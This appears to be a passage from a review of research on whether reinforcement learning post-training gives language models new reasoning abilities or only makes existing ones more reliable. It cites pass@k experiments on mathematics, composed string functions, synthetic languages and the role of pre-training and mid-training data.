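| Worked examples before RL | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| F, then 300 chains | 3% → 38% | 2% → 24% | 9% → 55% |
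| F and G separately | 0% → 0% | 0% → 50% | 0% → 0% |
| F and G, then 100 chains | 18% → 48% | 63% → 99% | 7% → 32% |
| F and G, then 300 chains | 89% → 100% | 99% → 100% | 53% → 97% |

RL did not improve models that had learned only F. They never produced a correct chain, so they could not learn what G does.

Models that had learned F and G separately performed both almost perfectly, but none solved any test problem in 64 attempts. RL then helped only Gemma. Qu found in the training logs that, before RL, Gemma had solved 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts. These rare successes were apparently enough for RL to build on, so a pass@64 of zero on the test problems doesn't prove that RL will fail.

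With 300 chains, Qwen3 could already solve most problems within 64 attempts before RL. RL mainly made it more reliable, raising its pass@1 from 75% to 99%.

The models that learned F and then trained on 300 chains had seen G only inside chains. They learned to use it there, but when Qu tested them on G alone, they were right at most 1% of the time. A test of separate skills can therefore miss a skill that the model has, just as a probe on the last layer can miss a feature in an earlier one. Here the models learned G from the worked examples, and RL only made them use it more reliably. Qu concedes that the experiment doesn't show whether testing the skills separately improves predictions of what RL will do, compared with only checking whether the model ever produces a full solution.

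### Making likely answers more reliable

The best-known evidence that the base model sets a ceiling comes from *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which compared models before and after RL on mathematics, programming and visual problems, with $k$ up to 1,024. Its mathematics experiments used Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion.

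The RL models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, the largest base model was ahead by about 9 points with 128 attempts. In a separate training run, the success rate on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% with one attempt (pass@1) but fell with 256 attempts (pass@256). Six RL algorithms gave similar results.

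With this many attempts, a model might reach the right answer by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind rare successes. They looked at school-level mathematics problems that each model had answered correctly in fewer than 5% of attempts. The base model had found valid reasoning at least once for 24 of its 25 problems, and the RL model for 23 of its 25. On a much harder contest, the figures were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6. Guessing therefore doesn't explain the base models' lead. The same pattern appeared in programming, where it's very hard to pass all of a program's tests by chance.

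The base model could also solve nearly all the contest problems that the RL model solved. Yue and colleagues also argue that the RL model's reasoning already existed in the base model, because the base model scored it as likely text. But they checked this on only two problems, and a solution made of familiar steps might score as likely even if the model would almost never produce the whole solution.

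Newer experiments suggest that the reversal depends partly on the RL method. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) tested several methods on Qwen3-4B. GRPO had the highest pass@1 but fell below the base model at $k=512$ on both benchmarks. A method that only penalizes wrong answers stayed ahead of the base model, and its lead grew with $k$. This may be because it doesn't concentrate probability on the first solutions that work.

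The effect of RL also depends on the model it starts from. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) applied RL to a model partway through pre-training, and both pass@1 and pass@32 rose on a set of school mathematics problems. When they fine-tuned the same model on worked solutions before RL, pass@1 kept rising during RL but pass@32 fell.

Longer training might help too. *ProRL*, a 2025 paper by Liu, Diao and colleagues, argues that prolonged RL on varied tasks lets a model solve problems its base model can't solve even with extensive sampling. *Ring-Zero* (2026), which applied RL to a trillion-parameter model, provides more mixed evidence. Pass@1024 rose early in training and then leveled off, while pass@1 kept climbing. The paper describes the early gains as the discovery of reasoning patterns that had been dormant since pre-training, so it doesn't attribute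 the patterns to RL alone.

We can't answer this question from the abilities of the strongest models of 2026 either, because these models go through several stages of training and their final performance doesn't show which stage produced a given ability.

### Combining skills

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, tested whether RL can teach a model to combine skills it has learned separately. They wrote 25 functions that change a string of text, for example by removing vowels or repeating each letter, and gave them meaningless names such as "func_16". Llama 3.1 8B learned what each function does from worked examples. The researchers then trained it on pairs of functions, such as func_2(func_16(x)), and tested it on combinations of functions that this second stage had left out.

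They also tried rejection fine-tuning, in which the model generates answers and then learns to imitate the correct ones. These are the accuracies on new combinations:

| Second stage of training | Two functions | Three functions |
|---|---|---|
| RL on single functions | below 25% | near 0% |
| Rejection fine-tuning on pairs | 15% | at most 2.6% |
| RL on pairs | 64% | 27% |

RL on pairs even helped with combinations of four functions, where accuracy rose from 1% to about 15% in a closely related run. On five-function problems, a model trained with RL on single functions and pairs was 4 points ahead of the base model with one attempt and about 25 points ahead with 1,024 attempts. On problems with one or two functions, its lead shrank as the number of attempts grew, as in the experiments of Yue and colleagues. The same training can therefore look like sharpening on easy problems and like a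 new ability on hard ones. A benchmark that averages over both may hide the apparent new ability.

The skill also carried over to Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. RL on the string functions raised accuracy on three-number problems from about 17% to 35%, even though the model did no RL on Countdown. But the model first had to learn the basics of Countdown from worked examples, and it failed completely without them.

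*OMEGA* (2025) found that RL improved individual mathematical skills but that models usually couldn't combine them. Yuan and colleagues suggest that this is because OMEGA's training didn't reward combining skills. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) supports this explanation. It found that training on separate skills didn't reliably help with tasks that combined them, but that training on the combined tasks also improved the separate skills.

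### Was the combination really new?

Llama's pre-training text probably included plenty of code in which one function calls another. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, note that RL might therefore have strengthened Llama's existing tendency to combine functions. To rule this out, they pre-trained a small model from scratch on an artificial language, so they knew everything it had been trained on.

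The language has rules for replacing a group of letters with a single letter. One rule might turn "ae" into "c", and another "bc" into "a". The pre-training data contained chains of these steps in both directions. In RL, the model had to reduce a long word to one target letter, and it got a reward only for the final result. Solving the harder problems one rule at a time would have taken more than the 256 tokens allowed for an answer, so the model needed shortcuts, such as turning "bae" directly into "a".

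The base model solved none of the 32 hardest problems in 1,024 attempts each. After RL, the model could solve such problems within 16 attempts. The researchers could check every step against the rules of the language, and they found that the model first got better at single steps and later began to use valid shortcuts, which it reused on other problems.

Rejection fine-tuning produced many more invalid shortcuts than GRPO. It trains the model to copy everything in a successful answer, including steps that broke the rules without making the answer fail. GRPO also compares successful and failed answers to the same problem, so it discourages steps that are more common in the failed ones.

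These results depended heavily on the pre-training data. Abdulsalam and colleagues made two versions with about the same number of shortening steps, but in one of them these steps followed each other less often. RL produced far fewer shortcuts after pre-training on that version. The model evidently needed to see short sequences of these steps during pre-training, as well as the individual rules.

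Something similar happened with Qwen3-4B, a much larger model pre-trained on ordinary text. The model had to simplify logic circuits whose gates had unfamiliar names. Before RL, it solved 39 of 40 problems that fitted within the length limit, but it rarely solved longer ones even in 1,024 attempts. After RL, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 out of 40 at four increasing levels of difficulty, with 16 attempts at each problem. It also used a shortcut that training had never required, that "X or (Y exclusive-or Y)" always equals X, and applied it correctly in 7 of 9 circuits.

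These experiments are good evidence that RL can build a procedure the base model almost never produces. But the new procedures are shorter ways of doing something the model could already do step by step, and the length limit was largely what kept it from solving the problems. Qwen3 had also probably seen the rules of logic in pre-training, so RL may have taught it to apply them to the unfamiliar gates.

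RL doesn't always find a better method, even when the model gets plenty of rewards. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) taught a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to solve arithmetic puzzles from worked examples. Some puzzles asked for the result of a series of operations, and others gave the result and asked for the starting number. One version learned only to work forward from the start, another learned only to work backward from the result, and a third learned both methods but chose between them at random.

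All three versions were about 80% accurate before RL, which used longer puzzles. The model with both methods learned which one suited each type of puzzle and reached at least 95%. The forward-only model leveled off at about 60% and the backward-only model at about 50%. Before RL, the forward-only model already solved 60% to 65% of the short puzzles that suited the backward method, so a complete lack of rewards can't explain why it never discovered that method. Joining familiar steps into a shortcut may be a smaller change than inventing a different approach.

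### How much prior exposure does RL need?

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, measured how the effect of RL depends on a model's earlier training data. They pre-trained models with 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of artificial word problems. They counted an answer as correct only if every reasoning step was also correct.

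In one experiment, pre-training covered problems with 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. RL raised pass@1 on problems in this range but never pass@128, regardless of which problems were used for RL. When RL used problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could solve occasionally, pass@128 rose on those problems and on problems with 15 to 20 operations. The largest gain was 42 points. RL on problems that were already easy or far too hard worked less well.

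Differences in how heavily pre-training covers each task could explain some of the conflicting results. Zhang, Neubig and Yue suggest that Yue and colleagues found a limit to what reinforcement learning can add because they tested mathematics and programming, which pre-training covers heavily. *ProRL* and Yuan and colleagues reported larger gains on artificial tasks, which pre-training hardly covers.

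In a second experiment, the researchers varied how often one kind of story appeared in pre-training. The same arithmetic can appear in a problem about animals in a zoo or one about teachers in a school. Pre-training included problems of every length for one story type, but only the simplest two-operation problems for the other. RL then used both types equally, in problems of up to 20 operations.

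When the second story type made up 0% or 0.1% of the pre-training data, RL failed to teach the model to solve problems of that type. At 1%, RL succeeded even on problems with 20 operations, and pass@128 rose by up to 60 points. The model needed only simple examples of the second type, because it could combine them with the longer reasoning it had learned from the first.

That 1% is still a lot of text. If it refers to tokens, it is about 100 million of them, or one per model parameter. The threshold could be very different for a larger model or for natural text. *Facts in Stats* found a related effect in pre-training, where a model had to be trained on facts in varied contexts before it could recall them in new ones.

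A developer who finds such a gap can fill it before starting RL. One way is mid-training, an extra stage in which the model continues to predict text but on data closer to the later task. Zhang, Neubig and Yue found that mid-training followed by RL beat RL alone by 10.8 points on the hardest problems when both used the same total compute. Using most of the compute for mid-training gave the highest pass@1 on problems slightly beyond the original range, while using most of it for RL worked better on much harder ones.

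Learning from a stronger model can also help. Yue and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on solutions by DeepSeek-R1 had a higher pass@$k$ than its base model at every value of $k$. Cai and colleagues needed far fewer solutions. In each of three rounds, they chose 20 problems that the current model solved rarely or not at all, fine-tuned it on a teacher's solutions, and then used RL. Across five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, this raised average pass@256 on mathematics benchmarks by 9.8 points over the base models, while ordinary RL lowered it by 0.5 points.

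Solutions to so few problems probably didn't teach the models much new mathematics. The researchers asked the teacher to reflect on its work and try several approaches, so the models may mainly have learned to search more effectively with skills they already had.
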